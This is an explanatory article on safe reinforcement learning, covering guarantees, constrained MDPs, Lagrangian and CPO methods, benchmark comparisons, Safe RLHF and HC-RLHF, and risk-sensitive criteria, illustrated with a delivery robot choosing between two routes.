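# Safety guarantees and performance in safe reinforcement learning: expected-value criteria, parameter uncertainty, and when uncertainty can be made low enough

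## What safe exploration asks for, and what a guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots, cool data centres and help train large language models. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where some of the agent's trials can do damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected return where it also matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. This definition is broad, and researchers have interpreted it to mean quite different guarantees.

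The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The return is the sum of rewards along one run, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because chance affects the transitions, the same policy can yield different returns on different runs. The standard objective is therefore the expected return, the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

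The agent does not know the transition probabilities at first, so it has to explore to find a good policy, trying actions whose results it cannot predict. One common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. A random action might lose a few points in a video game, but it may break a physical machine. García and Fernández observe that most exploration rules do not account for which actions are risky. Safe exploration means gathering experience of an unknown environment without causing unacceptable damage. This is difficult because an agent without prior knowledge learns what is dangerous through the same trials that expose it to the danger.

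### A delivery robot with two routes

A robot makes one delivery per trip and chooses between two routes. The long route gives a return of 6, and the robot never falls. The short route gives a return of 10 unless the robot falls, which happens with probability p and gives a return of −100. The short route's average return is therefore 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p, which is higher than the long route's when p is below 4/110, or about 0.036. The true p is 0.01, so the short route returns 8.9 on average, 2.9 more per trip than the long route.

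The robot does not know p, and it learns nothing about p by taking the long route. If it always takes the long route, it will never fall, but it will give up 2.9 per trip for as long as it operates. If it tries the short route a hundred times to estimate p, it will fall once on average. If p were 0.2 instead, those hundred trials would cause twenty falls on average, and the short route would not be worth taking.

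### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

This example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the robot is told that p is exactly 0.01, it cannot predict whether the next trip will end in a fall. This is inherent uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about p itself, such as whether it is 0.01 or 0.2. The value is fixed but unknown, and each trip on the short route gives a little more information about it. Curi's doctoral thesis on model-based methods uses the other common names, aleatoric for inherent uncertainty (with sensor noise as the example) and epistemic for parameter uncertainty, which comes from scarce data.

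Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the distinction into a single equation for how the state s changes under an action a:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + ω_t

The function f describes the unknown dynamics, and ω is random noise. More data improves the agent's estimate of f but does not reduce the noise.

A robot's experience reflects both kinds of uncertainty at once. If the robot falls within its first three trips on the short route, p may be high, or the robot may have been unlucky. About 49% of robots would fall that early at p = 0.2, and about 3% would at p = 0.01. A fall that early is therefore strong evidence that p is high, but it does not prove it.

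The distinction also separates two families of safe methods. One limits the average damage from inherent randomness, typically in a constrained MDP, where expected cost must stay below a limit. The other plans for an uncertainty set, which contains the environment models consistent with the evidence.

### How researchers came to the question

Concern with risk in sequential decisions is older than the term "safe reinforcement learning"; García and Fernández trace risk-sensitive objectives back to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel stated the exploration problem clearly in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They asked for policies that perform acceptably under all likely dynamics while collecting information for later improvement. Their example is a robot helicopter that has watched an expert perform a manoeuvre a few times. Its model of its own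 flight is inaccurate, so it should experiment with variations, but repairs are expensive. They conceded that nobody can rule out every accident and that the user has to accept some low probability of a crash. This concession is hard to avoid in a continuous and random world, and most later work makes it in some form.

García and Fernández then sorted the literature into two branches. In the first, the designer changes the objective. The agent may maximise its worst-case return, trade return against a measure of risk such as variance, or maximise return under a constraint. The remaining methods in this branch use criteria from finance. In the second branch, the designer keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge (initial data, demonstrations, advice from a teacher) or a risk measure that guides the choice of actions. García and Fernández acknowledge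 that the branches overlap, because changing the objective also changes which actions the agent tries.

Parameter uncertainty is only one subdivision of the worst-case criterion in this scheme. It has since become much more central, and recent methods no longer fit in a single category. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, limit expected cost, require the limit to hold under every model that remains plausible, and rely on a policy supplied in advance. The classification is still a good guide to how a method works, but it is little help in understanding what the method guarantees.

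### The four parts of a guarantee

For these methods, a guarantee is a proved statement that a named harm stays within a limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, calls for safety claims to come with clearly defined hazards and evidence that covers the relevant conditions of learning and operation. For a mathematical guarantee, this means stating the harm, the period, the probability and the assumptions.

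Moldovan and Abbeel gave three definitions of safe exploration, each for a different application. A robot that crawls through an earthquake site must always be able to get back to where it came from. A chemical plant that tunes its process must keep expected revenue above a minimum. A helicopter must stay within ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which experienced pilots say it would land safely if its controls shut down. They tested the first definition on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5, where the agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. A standard explorer called R-max, which seeks out unknown squares, risked getting stuck in regions with no way out. Their own explorer moved only where the known part of the map guaranteed a way back, and it uncovered the whole region it could safely reach.

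Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, call that definition too strict because it excludes tasks in which the robot cannot return or has no reason to.

A safety requirement can cover all of learning or only the time after it. Wendl and colleagues set the stronger requirement, tolerating weak performance during learning but requiring the safety limit to hold in every episode. Many well-known methods offer less. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 18 methods that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost. Twelve have no safety proof, five have one that applies only after learning has converged, and one has a proof that also covers training. Of the eight methods whose limit must hold at every step with probability one and a fixed threshold, seven have a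 safety proof that covers training, but only one of the eight also has a proof of near-optimal return. The survey lists a selection of methods, so these proportions may not hold more widely, but the pattern fits the trade-off in the robot example. Some entries also count as "safe during training" simply because they learn from recorded data and do not interact with the environment until learning is over.

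The probability in a guarantee needs the most careful reading. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety in three levels. At the highest, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability. At the lowest, the designer only encourages safe behaviour, for example with a penalty. The paper also places limits on expected cost at this lowest level, which seems a little harsh given that such limits can come with rigorous proofs, but is justified because the average cost can stay within its limit while single runs far exceed it. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that under random disturbances a system generally cannot satisfy a constraint with probability one without a further assumption, such as a bound on the size of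 the disturbances. Gaussian noise, the most common choice in proofs, has no such bound.

A stated probability may also refer to something other than the harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays below a threshold d in every episode. The expected cost is an average over the noise within an episode, which is inherent uncertainty. The high probability concerns parameter uncertainty, because it refers to the data the agent happens to collect and the models its algorithm happens to sample. If the failure probability δ is 5%, there is a 95% chance that the average cost stays below d throughout learning, which does not imply that 95% of episodes are free of accidents.

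Assumptions carry the rest of the weight, since, as Brunke and colleagues stress, safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the statement of the problem. Vignola and colleagues are blunter: without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe. The robot shows why. If it knew nothing at all in advance, the long route might be the deadly one, and "the long route never falls" is already a piece of prior knowledge. In the proof by Wendl and colleagues the list is longer:

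- the noise is Gaussian;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs change no faster than known rates;
- the complexity of the dynamics has a known bound;
- the agent's error margins contain the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ;
- the agent starts with a policy that respects the cost limit under every model it initially considers plausible.

An engineer can check some of these for a given machine, but the bound on complexity is much harder to check because it concerns the function the agent has not yet learned.

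A numerical safety target is weaker than a guarantee, as the experiment by Pecka and colleagues illustrates. They trained a tracked search-and-rescue rover to cross a wooden pallet by tilting its flippers. A simulator marked a trial as unsafe if the rover tipped over, hit the ground or an obstacle hard, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor. In most runs, the algorithm had to keep the expected share of safe trials at 80% or more, but the measured share was below 80% most of the time. Without the constraint, safety dropped to almost zero, and one such run reached a higher reward than any constrained run. As a separate protection, the real rover executed a policy only after that policy had passed in the simulator. This check works if the simulator never passes a policy that is unsafe in reality, an assumption that the 80% target does not test.

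### Two promises for one robot

Suppose the delivery robot will make 100 trips, and two engineers define safety differently. One requires the expected number of falls over the 100 trips to be at most two. The other requires at least a 95% chance that the robot completes all 100 trips without falling. With p = 0.01, the possible plans compare as follows.

| Plan for 100 trips | Expected total return | Expected falls | Chance of at least one fall |
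|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Short route on 5 trips, long on 95 | 614.5 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Always the short route | 890 | 1 | 63% |

The first engineer can send the robot by the short route every time. The second can allow at most five short trips, because a sixth would push the chance of a fall above 5%. Each robot is "safe" by a definition in regular use, yet their expected returns differ by 275.5. The calculation takes p as known, so none of this difference comes from uncertainty about p.

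The chance of at least one fall never exceeds the expected number of falls, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate different types of constraint. An engineer who wants at most a 5% chance of any fall in a hundred trips can therefore set the budget for expected falls at 0.05 per hundred trips. With a budget of two falls, the inequality only shows that the chance is at most 2, which is true of any probability.

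The period a budget covers matters as much as its limit. Suppose the first engineer's budget applies only to the final policy, and p is 0.2. The robot could try the short route twenty times, fall four times on average, then settle on the long route and still satisfy the budget.

The robot, however, does not know p. If p were 0.03, the short route would still have the higher expected return, 6.7 against 6. But always taking it would mean three expected falls per hundred trips, which is over the first engineer's budget, and the second engineer's plan of five short trips would carry a 14% chance of a fall. To choose the route with the higher expected return, the robot only has to know that p is below 0.036. To keep the first promise while always taking the short route, it has to know that p is at most 0.02. To keep the second promise with five short trips, it has to know that p is at most about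 0.0102.

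## Maximising expected return under a limit on expected cost

A robot that only maximises expected return does not treat safety separately from reward. With p = 0.01, the delivery robot takes the short route on every trip because that route returns 8.9 on average and the long route returns 6, despite a 63% chance of at least one fall in 100 trips. Each fall counts as −100, but safe trips can make up for it. A short trip without a fall earns 4 more than a long trip, and one with a fall earns 106 less, so 27 safe short trips outweigh one fall. Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on the −100 assigned to a fall, and designers often have no good way to put a number on damage.

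Raising the penalty makes the robot more careful, but the change is abrupt. At p = 0.01, the robot always takes the short route when the penalty is 389 per fall and always takes the long route when it is 391. The switching point also depends on p, which the designer does not know. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

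In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. They recommend stating the safety requirement as a limit and letting the algorithm find the penalty.

### The constrained MDP and the price of a fall

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with two additions: a cost for each step, which is separate from the reward, and a budget d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

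maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A designer can also define several costs, each with its own limit. If the number of states is finite and the agent knows all the transition probabilities, linear programming solves the problem exactly.

Suppose the robot's designer takes the damage out of the return, so that a fall earns 0 and has a cost of 1, and suppose that p is 0.04 and the budget is 0.02 falls per trip. The short route now returns 9.6 on average but has twice the permitted cost, and the long route returns 6 at no cost. (With the old penalty of 100 still in the return, the short route would return only 5.6, so the long route would be better.) The best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which returns 7.8 on average and uses exactly the permitted budget.

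A robot that must always choose the same route has to take the long one, which loses 1.8 per trip. More generally, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, cite a proof that one constraint requires randomising in at most one state, provided that the starting state is fixed and reward and cost have the same discount factor. They limited their own algorithm to deterministic policies, partly because these are more predictable. With the coin toss, each short trip still has a 4% chance of a fall, and the robot meets its budget only by making fewer short trips.

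Linear programming is no help when the agent does not know the probabilities or when there are too many states. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which moves the limit into the objective by means of a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats four steps:

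1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. It averages the recorded costs to estimate J_C.
3. It updates the price to max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a step size. The price goes up when the policy is over budget and down when it is under.
4. It improves the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc in place of the reward r, where c is the cost of the step.

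The robot's two routes are equally attractive when 9.6 − 0.04λ = 6, which gives a penalty λ of 90 per fall. If λ starts at 0, α is 100 and the robot makes 100 trips between updates, each update raises λ by 100 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 2 as long as the robot takes the short route. λ therefore reaches 90 after 45 updates. By then the robot has made 4,500 short trips with 180 expected falls, twice as many as the limit allows.

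After that, the robot switches to the long route each time the price rises just above 90, and back to the short route when the price drops again. It never settles on the coin toss. Its policies alternate between an expected cost of twice the budget and zero, and only the average over many of them matches the budget. Starting with a price of 200 would avoid the early falls, but the robot would then spend 5,500 trips on the long route before trying the short one. A neural network's behaviour changes more gradually, so real training curves swing less sharply, but the delay in the price causes the same kind of overshoot.

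### What a limit on the average guarantees

A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of an accident. Geibel and Wysotzki consider tasks in which a run ends if it reaches an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They set the cost to 1 if the run ends in an error state and to 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of ending in an error state. A budget of d = 0.01 therefore limits that probability to 1%.

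One test used a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, where 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. The chance of ending in an error state had to stay below 13% from every starting square. A policy that ignored this limit had an average value of 0.46 and exceeded the limit when starting from two of the squares. The policy with the lowest possible risk had a value of 0.442, so safety reduced performance by at most 4% in this small example.

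The argument requires undiscounted cost. Many algorithms discount costs in the same way as rewards, which gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of 0.99^500, or about 0.007, and so satisfies a limit of 0.01. Geibel and Wysotzki discounted risk by the same factor as return because this ensures that their algorithm converges for a fixed weighting of the two. They used the discounted risk for learning but checked the undiscounted risk against the limit.

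For other costs, the general result is Markov's inequality. If the total cost C of a run is never negative and its average is at most d, then

P(C ≥ c) ≤ d/c.

Costs are never negative, so episodes costing at least c contribute at least c × P(C ≥ c) to the average. P(C ≥ c) is therefore at most the average divided by c. The inequality from the previous section, that the chance of any fall is at most the expected number of falls, is the case c = 1. Benchmarks typically set a budget of 25 per episode, so at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. The average alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy that costs 100 in every fourth episode and 0 in the rest averages exactly 25. To guarantee that at most 1% of episodes cost 100 or more, the designer would have to lower the budget to 1. With a budget of zero, the cost must be zero with probability one. The benchmark *HASARD* (2025)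 includes this setting and calls it a hard constraint. Designers who care mainly about the worst episodes can also constrain them directly, for example by limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes.

These statements concern the true expected cost, J_C, which the agent can calculate if it knows the environment's probabilities. Otherwise it has only an estimate, which needs a valid error bound before the statements apply. A robot that makes 100 short trips without a fall estimates the cost at zero, but a robot with a fall probability of p = 0.03 per trip would have a 5% chance of the same record. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.02, the robot would need 149 trips without a fall. Methods that enforce the cost limit under every model that remains plausible, such as that of Wendl and colleagues, build this kind of error bound into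 the learning.

### Why the limit can fail during training

Standard Lagrangian training has no such error bound. The agent estimates its expected cost from a limited batch of episodes, and the estimate can be far from the true value when harm is rare. At p = 0.04, a batch of 100 short trips contains four falls on average, but about one batch in eleven contains at most one. After such a batch, the Lagrange multiplier decreases even though the policy's expected cost is twice the limit.

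A more basic problem, which Achiam and colleagues point out, is that this kind of multiplier update ensures that the policy satisfies the constraint only at convergence, so earlier policies may violate it. Convergence can also be slow. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with the popular learning algorithm PPO, failed to converge within a million steps on six small tasks. The paper suggests slow convergence of the multiplier as the likely reason on two of them. These experiments used a cost limit of 0.5 because PPO-Lagrangian and a competing method seemed to struggle with smaller limits. But Markov's inequality gives a useful bound on how often bad episodes occur only when the cost limit is small.

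According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instability is a widely recognised problem even for algorithms with a single multiplier. The ordinary update adds up past excess costs, much like the integral part of a PID controller, the standard feedback device in industry. To reduce the oscillation, PID Lagrangian methods also respond to the size of the current excess and to how fast it is changing, so the multiplier adjusts sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its own update. These changes can reduce the overshoot, but they respond to measured cost, so they adjust the multiplier only after the agent has incurred that cost.

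The agent still has to experience harm in order to estimate it, which is the basic difficulty of safe exploration. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes this objection to Geibel's method, which has to visit error states such as car collisions or helicopter crashes repeatedly before it can avoid them. Ray and colleagues describe the same limitation in standard algorithms that have no model of the environment and no memory of old data, and so must keep having unsafe experiences to continue learning from them. On a physical machine, training itself uses up the permitted amount of harm and probably exceeds it.

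### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every policy within the limit during training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that have a predicted cost of at most d and are close to the current policy, within a "trust region". The trust region is needed because CPO predicts the new policy's cost from data collected with the old one, and such predictions are accurate only for similar policies. CPO also calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the previous one, so the multiplier does not lag behind.

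Achiam and colleagues proved that after an update the expected discounted cost satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where η is the size of the trust region and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change future cost in the worst state. The second term is the amount by which an update can exceed the limit, and it can be very large. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01 it comes to 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. A more cautious version of the update carries a proof that every policy stays within the limit, given a safe starting policy, but its steps would be too small to be practical. The working algorithm also estimates all the quantities from samples and simplifies the optimisation. It therefore includes a recovery step for when a policy ends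 up over the limit.

In the original experiments, CPO controlled a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid in tasks with one safety constraint each, and kept the cost close to the limit throughout most of training. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update usually ended within the limit but often over- or under-corrected during training. In one task, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. A high starting multiplier of 1,000 kept the simulated point safe but substantially reduced its return, as it did for the delivery robot.

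Two years later, a harder set of tests reversed this result. In November 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a collection of simulated environments for measuring progress in safe reinforcement learning. Three types of robot move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Each episode has a new layout and lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit on expected cost at 25 per episode, which allows unsafe interactions in an average of 2.5% of steps. They compared five algorithms on 18 environments, with three training runs in each. TRPO is an older relative of PPO, and both ignore cost unless combined with the Lagrangian method.

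| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

All values are relative to PPO. CPO's final policies still had 59% of PPO's excess cost, and it missed the limit in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, which matter more in these harder tasks. They also left out a component of the original CPO that predicts unsafe states and adds them to the cost, so the comparison is not quite fair to CPO. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost two thirds to three quarters of the return. For the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of zero, although ordinary PPO learned to walk and collect rewards.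 A policy that achieves nothing can easily satisfy a cost limit, so meeting the limit does not show that a policy is useful as well as safe.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

The budget of 25 is still the usual choice. *SGPC* (2026), for instance, uses it as the default and adds 15 and 5 as stricter tests. The broadest recent comparison is in *CRAX*, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026). This benchmark runs entirely on graphics processors, which makes it fast enough for long training. They trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually with ten runs each. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policy had an average cost below 25.

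| Method | How it treats cost | Tasks with the highest safe return (of 24) | Share of tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a price | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with PID | adjusts a price with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71% |
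| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | switches between raising return and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

The trade-off is similar to that in Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit most often but rarely had the best return. P3O most often had the best safe return but broke the limit on 29% of tasks. When Tomilin and colleagues varied PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced return considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

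For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the limit across the whole training period, using the easiest level of each task. P3O had the largest excess on most tasks, and when it trained a humanoid to run under a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training on that task, but all four ended within it. PPO with PID exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either of them did, so the faster-adjusting penalty reduced violations during training, even though its final policies were safe on fewer tasks. In two navigation tasks, every method had noticeable violations because the agent first had to find out what was unsafe.

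Lagrangian methods look worse in other experiments. In the training curves of *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stay above the cost limit for long periods, and CPO stays close to it or above. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report how costs vary from one episode to the next, which most benchmarks leave out. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In a task where a car had to reach a goal among puddles and a moving obstacle, about 79% of test episodes cost no more than 25, but 13.2% cost more than 100. In the hardest of three driving simulations, 31.6% of episodes cost more than 100. By Markov's inequality, at most a quarter of episodes can cost more than 100 if the average is 25 or less, so the policies in that simulation cannot have met even the average limit.

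Training time may explain part of the disagreement. The driving policies were trained for a million steps, and those in *CRAX* for 500 million. This difference would fit with a method that meets its limit late in training, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Tetteh and Fleming also tested a version of PPO-Lagrangian in which an image-recognition model gives the agent a bonus for situations that look safe. In the hardest driving setting, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. However, the share with zero cost and almost no return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove. In the easiest setting, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

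Small differences between methods in this literature may not be reliable. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score with three training runs per method, and about 22% with five. Safety Gym used three runs. In one task, changing one PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods from around 30 to about 81. Large differences, such as the loss of return under a Lagrangian constraint in Safety Gym, are more credible than the exact ranking of methods, but poor tuning may explain part of that loss.

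### Limits on average harm in language models

The same mathematics is used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. Ordinary RLHF often uses one score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead collects separate comparisons for each and trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The language model then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold, which Safe RLHF sets at zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the training as PPO with a multiplier that changes along with the policy,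 so Safe RLHF is essentially PPO-Lagrangian applied to text.

The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts and responses, and the cost can be negative. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores +99, the average is zero and the model satisfies the constraint, despite one extremely harmful response. Without other information about how the scores are distributed, the limit therefore does not bound the share of harmful responses. Markov's inequality cannot provide a bound here because it requires costs that are never negative.

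Safe RLHF also has no procedure for checking that the true average meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets. On the first, it trains a candidate model under a deliberately strict constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold. On the second, it tests the candidate. From m responses with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, it calculates the upper confidence bound

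U = C̄ + t · s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted failure probability δ. If U is at most zero, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model. The strict constraint in the first stage is there to make a pass more likely, while the guarantee comes from the test.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof assumes that the average test score follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They acknowledge that new phrasing or deliberate attempts to avoid detection would weaken the guarantee. Harm is measured by the cost model's scores, so the proof does not cover errors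 in that model. The guarantee also applies only to the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's responses were unsafe according to the cost model.

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the method 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 resulting models was unsafe. If the runs had been independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%, but the runs resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

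A second experiment used a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, and lowered the limit on average cost in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, and HC-RLHF met all five. Each limit was tried in a single run, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test.

The stricter constraint did not make the responses less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. Since a tighter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, the gain in helpfulness presumably comes from differences in how well training worked, and it may not carry over to other models.

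A stronger requirement would apply the cost limit to each prompt separately, so that harmless answers to ordinary questions could not offset a harmful answer to a dangerous one. Harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt could still offset each other. Such a limit would be harder to verify, because a test with one response per prompt gives very little information about the average for any single prompt. Training would also be harder, because a limit for each prompt is a limit for each state of the constrained MDP, and the Lagrangian method then needs a multiplier for every state, typically produced by a second neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* finds that such a network makes the oscillation worse, in part because it can carry a large multiplier over from a dangerous state to safe states nearby.

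## Criteria that give weight to bad outcomes

A limit on average cost lets an agent offset one very bad run with many good ones. Some researchers instead change what the agent maximises, so that bad returns count for more than in an average. The four main criteria, roughly from least to most cautious, are return minus variance, exponential utility, conditional value at risk and the worst possible outcome. With its original returns, the delivery robot gets 10 for a short trip without a fall, −100 for a short trip with a fall and 6 for a long trip. The long route is worth 6 under every criterion because its return never varies, so the criteria differ only in how they value the short route.

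### Return minus variance

The simplest criterion, which Markowitz proposed for investment portfolios in 1952, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return:

maximise E[R] − k · Var(R).

The short route's variance is 110² · p(1 − p), or about 120 at p = 0.01. Its value is therefore 8.9 − 120k, and the robot takes the long route if k is above about 0.024.

One limitation that García and Fernández list is that variance penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. A third route that returned 6 on 99% of trips and 116 on the rest would have the same variance as the short route and would never be worse than the long one. But with k = 0.025 its value would be only 4.1, so the robot would reject it.

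Planning is also harder. Ordinary planning works backwards from the end of a run, which is possible because the best action in a state does not depend on the rewards collected so far. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows that it can depend on them when the criterion includes variance. In one of the paper's examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to collect 0 or 1 more. To keep the variance of the total at zero, the agent must collect 1 more if the first reward was 0 and decline the extra reward if it was 1.

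They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the agent knows every probability, so no efficient general method is known. In the proof, a run has a 50% chance of ending at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through n states and chooses in each whether to gain or lose a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding out whether zero variance is possible means deciding whether the n numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still found no existing approach that solves the finite-horizon problem efficiently.

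### Exponential utility and the sign of β

The second criterion transforms the return before averaging it:

maximise (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)].

For the short route at p = 0.01, this gives 6.14 with β = −0.02 and 9.55 with β = +0.02, compared with an expected return of 8.9. Negative β therefore makes the robot cautious and positive β makes it seek risk. When β is negative, exp(βR) is largest for the worst returns, so they dominate the average. Expanding the formula for small β shows the same thing:

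(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)] = E[R] + (β/2) · Var(R) + terms of order β².

A negative β subtracts variance, and a positive β adds it.

García and Fernández use two sign conventions for the risk parameter β. In their general definition, a positive β means risk aversion, which is correct for objectives of the form "return minus β times risk". In the exponential formula, they correctly say that a negative β means risk aversion. The sign also flips if the agent minimises costs instead of maximising returns.

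The robot switches to the long route when β is below about −0.0205. In the expansion, variance has a weight of 0.010 at that threshold, less than half the weight required for the switch under the variance criterion. The remaining terms make up the difference, because they penalise a rare, large loss more than variance does. As β becomes more negative, the short route's value approaches −100, its worst outcome.

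Planning with this criterion is easier than with variance. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the rewards collected so far multiply the value of every option by the same factor and do not affect the choice. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that a modified version of the usual planning equation is enough. Discounting complicates this, because multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t has the same effect as multiplying β by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the effective β after 100 steps is 37% of its original value. The agent therefore becomes less cautious during a run, and its best policy depends on the time step. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) uses undiscounted returns, which avoids this problem.

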